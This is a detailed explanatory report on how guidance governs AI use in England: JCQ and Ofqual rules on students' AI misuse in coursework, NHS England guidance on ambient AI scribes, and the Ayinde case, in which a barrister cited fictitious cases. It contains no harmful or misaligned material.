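|---|---|---|
| 2009 Act | Ofqual and awarding organisations | Yes, as statute |
| Conditions A6 and A8 | Awarding organisations | Yes; Ofqual can fine them or withdraw recognition |
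| Ofqual's statutory guidance on malpractice | Awarding organisations | They must have regard to it |
| Ofqual's advice note of April 2026 | Awarding organisations | No, it advises |
| General Regulations from JCQ | Schools and colleges | Yes, by contract |
| *AI Use in Assessments* | Schools, colleges and their teachers | Partly: the contract makes its "must" passages binding, and the rest advises |
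| The school's malpractice policy | Staff and students | Yes, under the school's own rules; its contract with the boards requires it to have one |
| Teacher's declaration | The teacher who signs | Yes; a false one is malpractice |
| Student's declaration | The student who signs | Yes; a false one is malpractice |

### What counts as misuse

JCQ issued the first edition of *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) about five months after ChatGPT appeared, and revised it in February 2024. The version on its website, *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), is the second revision, dated 30 April 2025. JCQ does not appear to have revised it since, although it has updated related documents, so the AI document still refers schools to paragraph 5.3(z) for the rule on malpractice policies. That rule is now in 5.3(x).

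JCQ defines misuse as using an AI tool without appropriate acknowledgement and submitting work that is not the student's own. Its examples are broader than this definition:

- copying or paraphrasing AI-generated content, in sections or as a whole answer
- using AI for part of the task, so that the analysis, evaluation or calculations are not the student's
- failing to acknowledge AI as a source of information, or acknowledging it poorly
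- giving deliberately incomplete or misleading references

Under the third example, a student who asks a chatbot to explain the causes of the First World War and then writes the essay unaided still commits misuse if they don't cite the chatbot.

Students may use AI for research and planning in many subjects, unless the board's specification prohibits it. They must name the tool and give the date it generated the content. They must also hand in their questions and the output in a form that nobody can edit, such as a screenshot, with a short explanation of how they used the material. Writing only "ChatGPT" in a bibliography is unacceptable, as is writing only "Google". Since September 2026 the coursework instructions have also required students to acknowledge the sources that the AI tool drew on. This may be difficult, because chatbots do not always give their sources and sometimes invent them.

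Students may not always know that they are using AI. JCQ's *Information for candidates* (2025), a sheet that schools must give to students, lists Google and Google Translate among its examples of AI tools. Pearson suggests advising students not to select "AI mode" in search engines. The boards allow spelling and grammar checks, but the current instructions prohibit students from using AI translation tools to generate assessed work.

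In an A level art and design malpractice case published by JCQ, a student researched in their first language and used DeepL, an AI translation tool, to translate the material into English for a sketchbook. OCR gave zero marks for the component because the student had not acknowledged the tool. The student had not realised that DeepL used AI, and had looked at its website without finding out how serious this was. The published account is hard to follow here because it also records that the student knew using DeepL was not allowed.

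### What honest use costs

Acknowledging AI use protects a student from a malpractice charge, but the teacher cannot award marks for any part of the marking criteria that the student relied on AI to meet.

JCQ gives two worked examples in which students receive a lower mark or grade for relying on AI, even though they fully acknowledged using it. An A level history essay would otherwise deserve 22 to 24 marks, but the teacher awards 20 because the student relied solely on an AI tool to compare three historical works and so cannot be credited with that skill. A business assignment for a BTEC, a vocational qualification, would otherwise earn a Distinction, but the student relied on AI to discuss how one of the businesses might respond to future changes. Since a Distinction requires every criterion at that level, the assignment receives a Merit.

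The two students use similar amounts of AI, but the history student loses a few marks and the business student a whole grade because their mark schemes work differently. The rule also gives students a reason to hide their AI use, since a student who admits it is sure to lose credit for that part, while one who hides it loses nothing unless somebody notices. Penalties for concealment therefore have to be severe enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with it.

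### When a teacher suspects misuse

If a school suspects misuse before the student has signed the declaration, it deals with the matter under its own policy and does not have to report it to the board. JCQ tells teachers not to refer such cases to the board for a decision. Once the student has signed, the school must report suspected misuse, and the board investigates and decides on any penalty. A teacher who finds a problem in an early draft can therefore still treat it as something to correct.

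Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) suggests that teachers with doubts about a student's work first ask the student to explain their thinking and describe how they worked. If doubts remain, the school should follow its malpractice procedures. JCQ recommends comparing the coursework with writing the student did in class, and lists possible signs of AI, including American spellings, untraceable references and chatbot disclaimers left in the text. Accepting suspect work without further investigation is likely to count as staff malpractice.

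The board's penalties start with a warning. The board can also remove the marks for a section or a whole component, disqualify the student from the qualification, or bar them from entering exams for a set period that can last years.

### A worked case: two history essays

In a case described by JCQ, a history teacher noticed that parts of two students' A level coursework did not match the rest of it or the way they normally wrote. The school ran both essays through detection software, which rated Candidate A's as highly likely to be AI-generated and Candidate B's as probably a mixture of AI and human writing. Candidate A admitted using ChatGPT to produce a guideline for the essay and claimed to have submitted the guideline by accident. Candidate B admitted using ChatGPT to improve existing passages and create new ones.

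Both candidates had signed the declaration, so the school reported them to AQA, their exam board, and confirmed that it had given them JCQ's information for candidates. AQA found malpractice in both cases. It disqualified Candidate A from the A level and took away all of Candidate B's coursework marks. JCQ does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that B had written some of the essay. The coursework counts for 20% of the A level, so B would drop at least one grade but could still get the qualification.

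Under its contract, the school had to refer the case to AQA because the declaration had already been signed. If the teacher had raised the same doubts about a draft, the school could have dealt with them itself, and both students might have had time to write their own essays.

The school's warnings to its students helped AQA's case, but a board can penalise AI misuse without them. In another published case, a school had taught students about plagiarism without mentioning AI. One student, who had found the teacher's help "too infrequent", argued that asking ChatGPT was no different from asking a teacher. OCR still gave zero marks for the affected parts, because it treats AI misuse as a form of plagiarism. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) acknowledged that some students might be about to submit work without ever having discussed with a teacher what was acceptable.

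### What Ofqual asked of the boards in 2026

On 3 March 2026 the chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, wrote to the exam boards about phones in exam halls and AI in coursework. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice (accessible)* (2026), he asked for immediate steps to raise awareness of what counts as AI misuse, and for stronger measures to deter, detect and prevent it. These had to include more rigorous authentication by both students and teachers. He also expected boards to make full use of their sanctions. In 2025, students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 malpractice cases of all kinds. Each board had to reply by the end of March with the specific steps it would take.

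Although the letter created no new duty, it came from the body that enforces Condition A8, and a board that ignored it would have had trouble showing later that it had taken all reasonable steps. The new authentication sheets followed within six months. In Ofqual's November *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), Bauckham thanked the boards for their action but announced that Ofqual would still propose changes to history and English A level coursework.

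In an advice note published on 27 April, Ofqual explains what reasonable steps might look like and states that it is not adding regulatory requirements. It asks awarding organisations to consider which of their assessments are most exposed to AI misuse. Long pieces of unsupervised writing carry more risk than live performances or physical objects. Students have more reason to cheat on work that counts for a lot, but they may also use AI on work that counts for very little because they don't see the harm.

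Ofqual suggests redesigning tasks, supervising students more closely, and asking students to sign a statement, before they begin, that they understand the rules. It also warns that these measures can cause problems. A student without internet access may be unable to show research skills the assessment is meant to test. Moderators, who check schools' marking on the board's behalf, may do so less well if they spend their time looking for AI use. A task about a very specific situation is harder for a chatbot, but it may make other kinds of cheating easier.

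If no measure is effective and proportionate, the board may need to consider "removing or replacing an assessment, where this is possible within regulatory requirements". This is not always possible, because Ofqual's own rules sometimes require the coursework. In A level geography, for example, each student must carry out an independent investigation into a question the student has developed. A board that concluded it could no longer protect the investigation could not drop it without persuading Ofqual to change the rule.

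Ofqual's note is only evidence of what Condition A8 requires, but Ofqual also decides whether a board's steps were reasonable. A board that kept an essay vulnerable to AI misuse, changed nothing and had no record of considering alternatives would be in a weak position. Even so, Ofqual would find it difficult to discipline a board for omitting any one step, because the note mostly lists things that boards "may" do or "should consider".

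### AI as a marker

Teachers mark most coursework, and the boards moderate a sample. Under *AI Use in Assessments*, a school may let teachers use AI tools to help with marking once it has considered data privacy, but an AI tool cannot be the sole marker. A teacher must review all the work and decide the mark.

JCQ's General Regulations have gone further since September 2026, requiring heads to ensure that teachers do not use AI as the "sole or primary" means of marking. Under the older wording, a teacher could read the essays and accept nearly all of the marks proposed by an AI tool. That now looks like using AI as the primary means. On City & Guilds' July 2026 form, assessors still confirm only that AI was not the "sole" form of marking. Both versions are hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a finished mark whether the teacher formed a view before seeing the tool's suggestion.

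Ofqual reached a similar position by interpreting its existing Conditions. In its 2024 statement on regulating AI, it took the view that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with the Conditions, because they require human judgement in marking decisions. It also raised the risks of bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Ofqual could revise this interpretation without a new Act, and JCQ has allowed for that by making its own restriction subject to further guidance from the regulators.

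Since September, the General Regulations have allowed exam boards to use students' work, including with AI tools, to improve and assure activities such as marking, moderation, grading and malpractice detection. Students cannot opt out of this, but they can opt out of having their work used to train examiners, to illustrate published reports or for research. The board must anonymise work before using it for those purposes.

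How far exam boards use AI to mark live work is harder to establish, because being allowed to use it doesn't show that they do. The use they have documented is detecting AI misuse by students. JCQ's published cases describe Pearson finding a suspect project in a regular review, AQA running all of one student's assessments through detection software, and WJEC using such software to check a school's suspicions. JCQ gives no example of a board letting AI decide a mark.

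### Detection software and the problem of proof

Detection software estimates how predictable a text is, on the theory that AI tends to choose common combinations of words and people vary theirs more. The score is not the probability that a student cheated. JCQ warns that accuracy varies with the AI tool, the mixture of human and AI writing and the student's command of English, and that editing AI text lowers the score. The software can miss students who disguise their use of AI and wrongly flag honest students who write plainly.

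Even a small error rate matters when few students cheat. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and 100 of them used AI without admitting it. A hypothetical detector catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 honest essays, which is 18. Almost one in five of the 98 students it flags are therefore innocent. If only 20 students had cheated, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent.

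A detector's flags are much more reliable if a teacher uses it only on essays that already look suspicious. If half of those essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 40 AI-written essays for every genuine one. This assumes that the teacher and the software make independent mistakes. An unusually polished style could mislead both, so the real ratio may be lower. JCQ's suggestion of using more than one detector has the same weakness, because several detectors measure much the same thing.

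In an advice note, Ofqual tells exam boards to treat AI detection tools as sources of evidence, not as the sole basis for a decision, and to consider the risk of false positives. JCQ wants schools to weigh detection results with everything else they know. The evidence in its published cases includes confessions, a match with the student's notes and a teacher's comparison with earlier work.

In the hardest case, a student typed a GCSE religious studies exam on a word processor. The examiner noticed frequent American spellings and language too sophisticated for a GCSE, and detection software gave a high probability of AI use. The student denied it. AQA decided that the student had used AI and removed all the marks for that component, and later did the same for other components that the software had flagged. After results came out, the school concluded that the marks were out of line with the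 student's previous attainment, and the investigation found that nobody had disabled the computer's internet access. Together, this evidence makes AI use quite likely. The examiner's suspicion and the detector's score would have been much weaker evidence on their own, since some British students use American spellings.

Boards normally decide malpractice cases on the balance of probabilities, so they do not need a confession. The student is in an even weaker position earlier, in school, because JCQ requires work to be "demonstrably" the student's own, and a teacher who remains unsure must refuse it without having to prove cheating. An honest student's best protection is a record of how the work developed. The coursework instructions already tell students to keep detailed notes of their research and planning. Dated drafts would also help, as would being able to discuss the essay confidently.

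### How a student can appeal

How a student can challenge a decision depends on who made it. If the teacher lowered the mark because of acknowledged AI use, the student can challenge it within the school. Schools must tell students their coursework marks before sending the marks to the board, let them request a review, and have a written internal appeals procedure for decisions about assessment. A student whose teacher refused to authenticate the work would normally start within the school too.

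After results, the school can ask the board to review its moderation of the coursework. Students at the school cannot apply directly, but if the school refuses to support a request, they can challenge the refusal through its internal procedure.

An appeal against a malpractice penalty goes to the exam board that imposed it. The head normally has to submit the appeal, which is awkward when the school reported the student. Boards usually accept four grounds: that they did not follow their published procedures, that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence, that new evidence has come to light, or that the penalty was disproportionate. An appeal based only on a false positive would probably fall under the second ground, and one based on dated drafts that the board had not seen would probably fall under the third. Remorse, a clean record and the loss of a university place are not normally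 accepted as grounds.

If the appeal fails, the school can ask Ofqual's Exam Procedures Review Service to look at the case. The service checks whether the board followed the correct procedures, but does not decide again whether the student used AI.

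## How does guidance control the use of AI in the NHS?

Exam boards control coursework through a contract with each school. NHS England has had less direct control over ambient scribes, the AI tools that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Since April 2025 it has issued guidance, which it has revised twice, along with a warning notice, a list of suppliers and advice on patient data. None of these documents is law, and they are written only for England. Laws on medical devices and patient data apply regardless, and two clinical safety standards fall somewhere between law and advice.

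### Encouragement, then a warning

NHS England first published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025 for boards and technology leaders, and the press took it as encouragement to use the tools. But on 9 June, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, sent out a "priority notification". He wrote that tools that did not comply with NHS standards were in wide clinical use, and that many of the vendors approaching NHS organisations had not met basic governance standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*, which quotes the letter.

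*Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), by Essex LMC, the local medical committee that represents GPs in its area, lists the notice's requirements for GP practices. Practices were not to use scribes that fell short of NHS standards. They had to assess clinical safety and data protection before using a scribe, and the product had to be registered as a medical device in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class.

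The notice was closer to a reminder than to an order, which is what news reports called it. Data protection law and the clinical safety standards already required both assessments. The demand for device registration went beyond those requirements, and NHS England dropped it for many products a year later.

The notice also placed liability for non-compliant tools on the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician, in a passage quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). NHS England cannot decide liability by issuing a notice, because a court would do that under the ordinary law of negligence. But a practice that received the notice would struggle to claim later that it had not been warned.

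### What a place on the registry means

Telling practices to avoid non-compliant products was of limited use while they had no easy way to identify compliant ones. NHS England responded with a self-certified registry, which lists suppliers that have declared, with evidence, that they meet set standards. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had 30 by 8 October, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* reported that Price-Forbes described it before the launch as a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of the technology.

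The entry requirements come from NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice to suppliers from October 2025. An applicant had to send:

- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard checklist for digital products, with its certificates
- proof of Class I registration and of a system for monitoring the product after sale
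- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study
- a document on the accuracy, limits and biases of the AI model
- a price list and a form showing which patient record systems the product connects to
- a video of up to three minutes for each capability
- a declaration signed by an authorised officer of the company

A procurement team acting for NHS England checks that the submission is complete and gives feedback on the videos. It does not test the scribe on real or simulated consultations. If a supplier reports that its notes are 98% accurate, the team checks that it has sent a document on accuracy, but the buyer must decide whether to believe the figure. The evidence of benefit may be a case study that the supplier wrote.

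The registry is still useful because it spares several thousand practices from each asking for the same paperwork and keeps out companies that have none. A signed declaration also gives buyers something to hold the supplier to, particularly if they copy it into the contract. But a busy GP could easily mistake a listing for approval. NHS England announced the registry under the title *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), but says in its guidance that it endorses none of the suppliers and that all assurance is a local matter.

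### The evidence for time saved

The same announcement cites a study sponsored by NHS England and led by the innovation unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital. The researchers evaluated one AI scribe in more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine NHS sites in London, including hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. With the scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. In A&E, clinicians saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

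An 8.2% reduction in a ten-minute GP appointment saves about 50 seconds. If the GP used to face the patient for six of those minutes, a 23.5% increase would make that almost seven and a half. An A&E doctor who saw 15 patients in a shift would see 17. These gains are useful, but the announcement also suggests that scribes could save "up to 2 or 3 minutes" per consultation. An 8.2% reduction saves two minutes only if the appointment lasts about 24 minutes. The larger figure may include time spent on notes that clinicians would otherwise write after the patient has left, but NHS England does not explain it.

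The study is much better evidence than a supplier's case study, but it has limits. It tested one product, so it cannot show that products from the other suppliers on the registry save as much time. All the sites were in London, and scribes may work less well with accents and dialects that are rarer there. None of the headline results covers the accuracy of the notes, which matters most for safety. In November 2026, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, from the regional body Health Innovation West Midlands, still described the effect of scribes on cost and safety as "not well understood".

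NHS England's planning framework for the next three years directs NHS organisations to deploy ambient scribing technology "at pace", according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Trust managers therefore receive both a target for adoption and a list of cautions from NHS England.

### What patients must be told

NHS England published its guidance on patient data, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, on 24 March 2026. It interprets data protection law and the common law duty of confidentiality. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reviewed the guidance before publication.

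Clinicians can rely on a patient's implied consent, rather than explicit consent, to use a scribe for that patient's own care, as they do when they share information with a colleague treating the same person. Implied consent only works if the patient knows what is happening, so the clinician must mention the scribe at the start of the session. NHS England supplies a short script for this. Once scribes are commonplace, it expects to relax the rule for patients already familiar with them, which shows that the rule is an interpretation and could change even if the law does not.

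A patient can refuse the scribe, and the clinician then cannot use it. This right comes from the law of confidentiality. Data protection law gives patients a separate right to object, which an organisation can override if it has compelling grounds, but doing so would not allow the clinician to record a patient who had refused.

NHS England treats the practice as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how the tool uses patients' data and is legally responsible for that use. The supplier should act only on the practice's instructions. If the supplier makes some of those decisions itself, it may become a joint controller and share that responsibility.

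The user must check every note before adding it to the record, and soon enough for the check to be meaningful. Once a professional has signed off the summary, the practice can delete the recording and the transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy but makes errors harder to trace. If a patient complains six months later that the note left out a symptom, nobody can listen to the conversation. NHS England also advises practices to audit the accuracy of their AI scribes, which they cannot do without keeping at least a sample of recordings for a while.

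### When a scribe is a medical device

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising determine the intended purpose. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which applies this definition to nine hypothetical products. The table lists seven.

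| What the product does | Medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation for a clinician to review | No | It documents what people said |
| Summarises the consultation for a clinician to review before saving | No | It adds nothing beyond the conversation |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No | It matches spoken words to a reference list |
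| Produces the same summary, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes | The maker claims a medical purpose |
| Summarises, with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses | Yes | A disclaimer does not cancel the feature |
| Suggests diagnoses from the conversation and the patient's test results | Yes | It is intended for diagnosis |
| Saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes | It acts on its own clinical judgement |

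A scribe that counts as a medical device also needs a class, which determines whether an outside body must certify it. Software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for making one, belongs in Class IIa and needs this certification. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, where the clinician is meant to rely on the estimate. Other scribes that count as devices will usually be in Class I, which requires no outside certificate.

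This guidance conflicts with what NHS England had been telling practices since June 2025. According to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, the notice required at least Class I status for any scribe that summarised consultations, and the registry asked every applicant for proof. If the MHRA is right, the law never required that status for a plain summariser. A supplier that registered one presumably had to claim a medical purpose that the product did not need.

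NHS England changed its position on the same day. In version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, it expects registration with the MHRA only "as applicable". The change has not been clear to everyone. The law firm Bird & Bird still advised suppliers, in its summary of version 3, that they would generally need device registration to join the registry.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summary is more than a transcript, because the software selects what is important enough to include. A doctor who reads a summary that omits the patient's remark about chest pain may make a different decision. The college also points out that two similar products could face different rules because of how their makers advertise them, which the MHRA's examples confirm. The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that some scribes compress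 the recording before transcribing it and discard sound that the software classes as unimportant, so part of the conversation may be missing before the software writes the summary.

The college is right that choosing what to leave out involves judgement, but the MHRA was interpreting regulations that depend on the manufacturer's purpose, and it could not use guidance to rewrite them. The loss of Class I status also matters less than it seems, because Class I never meant that anyone outside the company had tested the scribe. The loss of reporting duties is more serious. A device manufacturer must monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but the maker of a plain summariser now has no such duty under device law. Hospitals and practices are left to report any errors they notice through their own incident systems.

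Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, the national body that represents patients, found in August 2026 that AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. The NHS's safety investigators are examining scribes in hospitals but do not expect to report until summer 2027, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers.

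A software update can also bring a scribe under the medical device regulations, for example by adding a feature that suggests treatments. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells boards to have a process for reviewing such changes and to secure contractual rights to deal with them, including when the underlying AI model changes. The letter went to trusts, regional bodies and integrated care boards, which plan and fund local NHS services, but was not addressed to GP practices.

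### The clinical safety standards

Plain summarisers still come under two NHS standards on clinical risk, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. Both require written records of the risks and a clinical safety officer, a qualified professional who signs off the system as safe. The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018.

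NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards*, a web page last edited in October 2024, describes compliance as "mandatory" under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, but the legal duty was weaker. Until recently, health bodies only had to have regard to the information standards that ministers and NHS England publish under section 250 of the Act. A provider could depart from a standard if it had a justification, according to NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards*.

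Parliament has since strengthened the duty. Since 7 July 2025 the Act has required providers to comply with mandatory information standards, and since 5 February 2026 it has allowed standards to bind IT suppliers too. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies still need only have regard to the present versions of the two safety standards, though revised versions are likely to be made under the new powers. For now, DCB0160 has much the same legal status as *Keeping Children Safe in Education*.

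The review also found weaknesses in the standards themselves. NHS England held 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the requirements to be mandatory, and they consistently said that the ways of ensuring compliance were insufficient. They also identified AI governance as a gap. The public consultation, NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, closed on 11 September 2026.

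### Before a GP practice switches on a scribe

A practice in England that wants a scribe faces requirements from all these sources. Some are law and some are advice, and NHS England's checklists mix the two.

| Step | Where it comes from | Does it bind the practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the product is a medical device and, if so, check its registration | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | The regulations mainly bind the manufacturer; NHS England advises the practice to check |
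| Complete a data protection impact assessment | Data protection law | Yes, if the risk to patients is likely to be high |
| Write a safety case and a hazard log, with a safety officer's approval | DCB0160 | The practice must have regard to the standard |
| Obtain the supplier's own safety case | DCB0129 and NHS England's guidance | Advice |
| Connect the scribe to the patient record system | NHS England's guidance | Advice, though NHS England calls it essential |
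| Update the privacy notice and tell patients | Data protection law and confidentiality | Yes; the wording is up to the practice |
| Train staff and audit a sample of notes | NHS England's guidance | Advice, but it helps to show that the practice took care |
| Check each note before saving it | Data protection law and professional codes | Yes |

NHS England considers the impact assessment highly likely to be legally required for a scribe and has published a template. In the assessment, the practice describes what the tool records, where the data goes, who can see it and what could go wrong.

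The hazard log lists ways the scribe could harm a patient. For example, the scribe might record cancer as a diagnosis when the patient only said she was worried about having it. The practice enters this as a hazard, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and lists the controls, such as the doctor's check and a warning in staff training. In the safety case, the practice then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England advises connecting the scribe to the record system partly because copying and pasting can put a note into the wrong patient's file.

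Appointing a safety officer is the main obstacle for a small practice. SSLMCs told practices that this person must be a registered professional trained in DCB0160, and that it was unrealistic for each practice to have its own. Basic training is free for NHS staff, but the practitioner course costs £475 and has few places. The committees suggested that each integrated care board should fund a GP to do the job for many practices. They also warned that many boards could not yet give consistent advice, and that the practice remained responsible in those cases.

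NHS England has been slow to publish the templates that would help most. Version 3 of its guidance, published in July 2026, still gives "early 2026" as the date for example hazard logs and safety cases. Another of its web pages gives the date as 2026 and 2027.

Version 3 allows a practice to run a pilot only if it lasts no more than four months and is not used to avoid these requirements.

### Who is liable for a wrong note

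If a practice completes every step and the note is still wrong, the patient's claim will usually be against the practice or trust. Version 3 accepts, as the UKJT does, that NHS organisations may owe patients a duty they cannot delegate, and advises them to limit the cost by setting out the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. Using a compliant tool would not have protected Dr Hall, the invented GP who saved the draft unread, though the June 2025 notice may have led some readers to think otherwise by mentioning liability only for non-compliant tools.

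An individual GP is less exposed to damages than the notice suggests, because a state scheme has covered clinical negligence claims over NHS work in general practice in England since 2019. The greater risk is to the GP's registration, since GMC sanctions apply to the doctor personally and no scheme can cover them.

The GMC can act on a doctor's use of an AI scribe under its general code, *Good medical practice*, which requires doctors across the UK to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records, work within their competence and protect patients' confidentiality. These duties are the same whether the doctor types the note, dictates it or edits an AI draft. A doctor should be able to show that they read the draft, corrected it and understood the tool well enough to know its likely mistakes. A doctor who relies on a scribe in a language they do not speak would struggle to show that understanding,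 and NHS England advises having someone who knows the language check the translation.

The BMA has focused more on what the NHS should do for its members. When the June 2025 notice came out, BMA officials wanted the NHS to help doctors choose safe software, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. In its 2024 principles on AI in health care, the association called for proper safety assessment, staff training and clarity about legal liability. Day-to-day advice to GPs has come more from local medical committees, which have told practices not to adopt a scribe until they can show that it meets NHS standards.

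### The doctor with an app

All of this assumes that an organisation has decided to adopt a scribe. NHS England says in version 3 that the guidance is not meant for individuals who want to use tools without their organisation's supervision. It mentions them only as a risk for managers to consider.

A locum GP (a doctor who fills in at different practices) might record consultations with a general-purpose chatbot on a personal phone. The registry does not cover this, because it lists suppliers for organisations to buy from. Under DCB0160 the practice is meant to assess the risk, but it does not know about the app. The device regulations probably do not apply either, because the chatbot's maker claims no medical purpose for it and the MHRA's view is that misuse does not in itself give a product a new purpose. The most dangerous way of using AI to write notes is therefore covered by just one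 of the rules designed for scribes, the general instruction to use only approved products.

The older duties still apply. The locum has probably disclosed confidential information to a company that has no agreement with the practice, and the practice may have to explain this to the Information Commissioner. The GMC could investigate, and the practice could stop hiring the locum. But these things can happen only if someone finds out, and an accurate note looks the same whichever tool drafted it.

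NHS England may have been reluctant to write safety advice for a practice it wants to stop, because advice on using an unapproved app carefully might be taken as permission. But its guidance tells a doctor whose practice offers no scribe only to ask someone in the organisation. In a small practice, that person may be the doctor's practice partner, who knows no more about it.

### After NHS England

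The planned abolition of NHS England depends on the Health Bill, according to the health department's impact assessment, *Health Bill* (DHSC, 2026). The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) gave 7 and 8 September as the dates for the bill's report stage and third reading, two of its last steps in the first chamber.

The binding rules would remain in force after the change. The MHRA and the Information Commissioner's Office are separate from NHS England, and section 250 already lets the health secretary publish information standards, so DCB0129 and DCB0160 do not depend on NHS England. The guidance is less secure because no statute requires anyone to maintain it. The department could adopt it under its own name, and probably will, given how much the government wants the tools in use. But it would have to assign staff to update the guidance and answer questions from practices.

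NHS England stopped updating its Transformation Directorate's website on 31 March 2026, a week after publishing the guidance on patient data there. It moved its scribe pages to another site in April and published version 3 on its main website in July. A practice manager who bookmarked the guidance in spring may therefore be reading a page that is no longer maintained.

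## What must lawyers do when they use AI, and what happens when they do not?

An invented detail in a patient's record can go unnoticed for years, but lawyers' mistakes with AI tend to come out sooner because opponents in court usually look up the judgments cited against them. Judges in England and Wales have therefore had to decide what to do about lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. They have relied almost entirely on duties older than ChatGPT and have mostly treated the professional guidance on AI as background.

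### The duties that already bind lawyers

The SRA has two codes of conduct, one for individual solicitors and one for firms. The BSB's Handbook for barristers contains ten Core Duties and a longer set of rules. Both professions must comply with these rules. The table gives the provisions that matter most when a lawyer uses AI.

| Duty | Solicitors | Barristers |
|---|---|---|
| Not to mislead the court | Must not mislead the court by act or omission, or allow others to (paragraph 1.4); may put forward only properly arguable submissions (2.4) | Must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court (rules C3.1 and C9.1); must not draft a contention they do not consider properly arguable (C9.2) |
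| Competence | Must provide a competent service (3.2) | Must provide a competent standard of work (Core Duty 7) |
| Confidentiality | Must keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law or the client permits disclosure (6.3) | Must keep clients' affairs confidential (Core Duty 6) |
| Responsibility for others' work | Remain accountable for work that others do for them, and must supervise it effectively (3.5) | Are personally responsible for their own work, whoever helped with it (C20) |

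The solicitors' and barristers' codes treat careless lawyers differently. Paragraph 1.4 of the solicitors' code does not mention the solicitor's state of mind, while the barristers' rules only prohibit misleading the court "knowingly or recklessly". A barrister who honestly believed an invented case was real might not have broken that rule, but would still have done incompetent work. Either regulator can take a serious case to a disciplinary tribunal, which can strike a solicitor off the roll or disbar a barrister.

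By early 2024 lawyers also had several documents about AI, none of which added a duty. In October 2023 the BSB published a blog post about two New York lawyers who filed a submission written by ChatGPT that cited fictional cases. The SRA's *Risk Outlook* report, published in November, explained why language models produce plausible falsehoods. In January 2024 the Bar Council published *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), which advised barristers not to take a chatbot's output on trust. The Bar Council warned that misleading the court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent, and could lead to disciplinary proceedings.

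### Five cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde asked the London borough of Haringey for housing. The council decided that he did not have a priority need, and he asked for a review. When the council did not house him in the meantime, he applied for judicial review. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (one still in training), to draft the grounds of his claim.

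Forey cited five cases that do not exist, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. Another had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, although under the Act a council "may" do so.

The council's solicitor wrote to the law centre in February 2025 asking for the cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never received them. In March it sent the council a reply that she had drafted, which described the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. The council asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own misconduct. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. He did not believe her claim that she had copied a case from her own research list, because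 a case that does not exist could not have been on it. He could not determine whether she had used AI.

The case then went to two senior High Court judges, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, who heard it together with another under the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. They gave judgment on 6 June 2025 in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey still denied using AI, although she now thought she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising it. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and then denied it in a signed witness statement, either of which would be contempt of court.

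The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because the facts were hard to settle in a summary hearing and there were questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior and working beyond her competence, but she had already put false cases before another court. The court referred her to the Bar Standards Board, asked it to look at her supervision as well, and warned that its decision on contempt was not a precedent.

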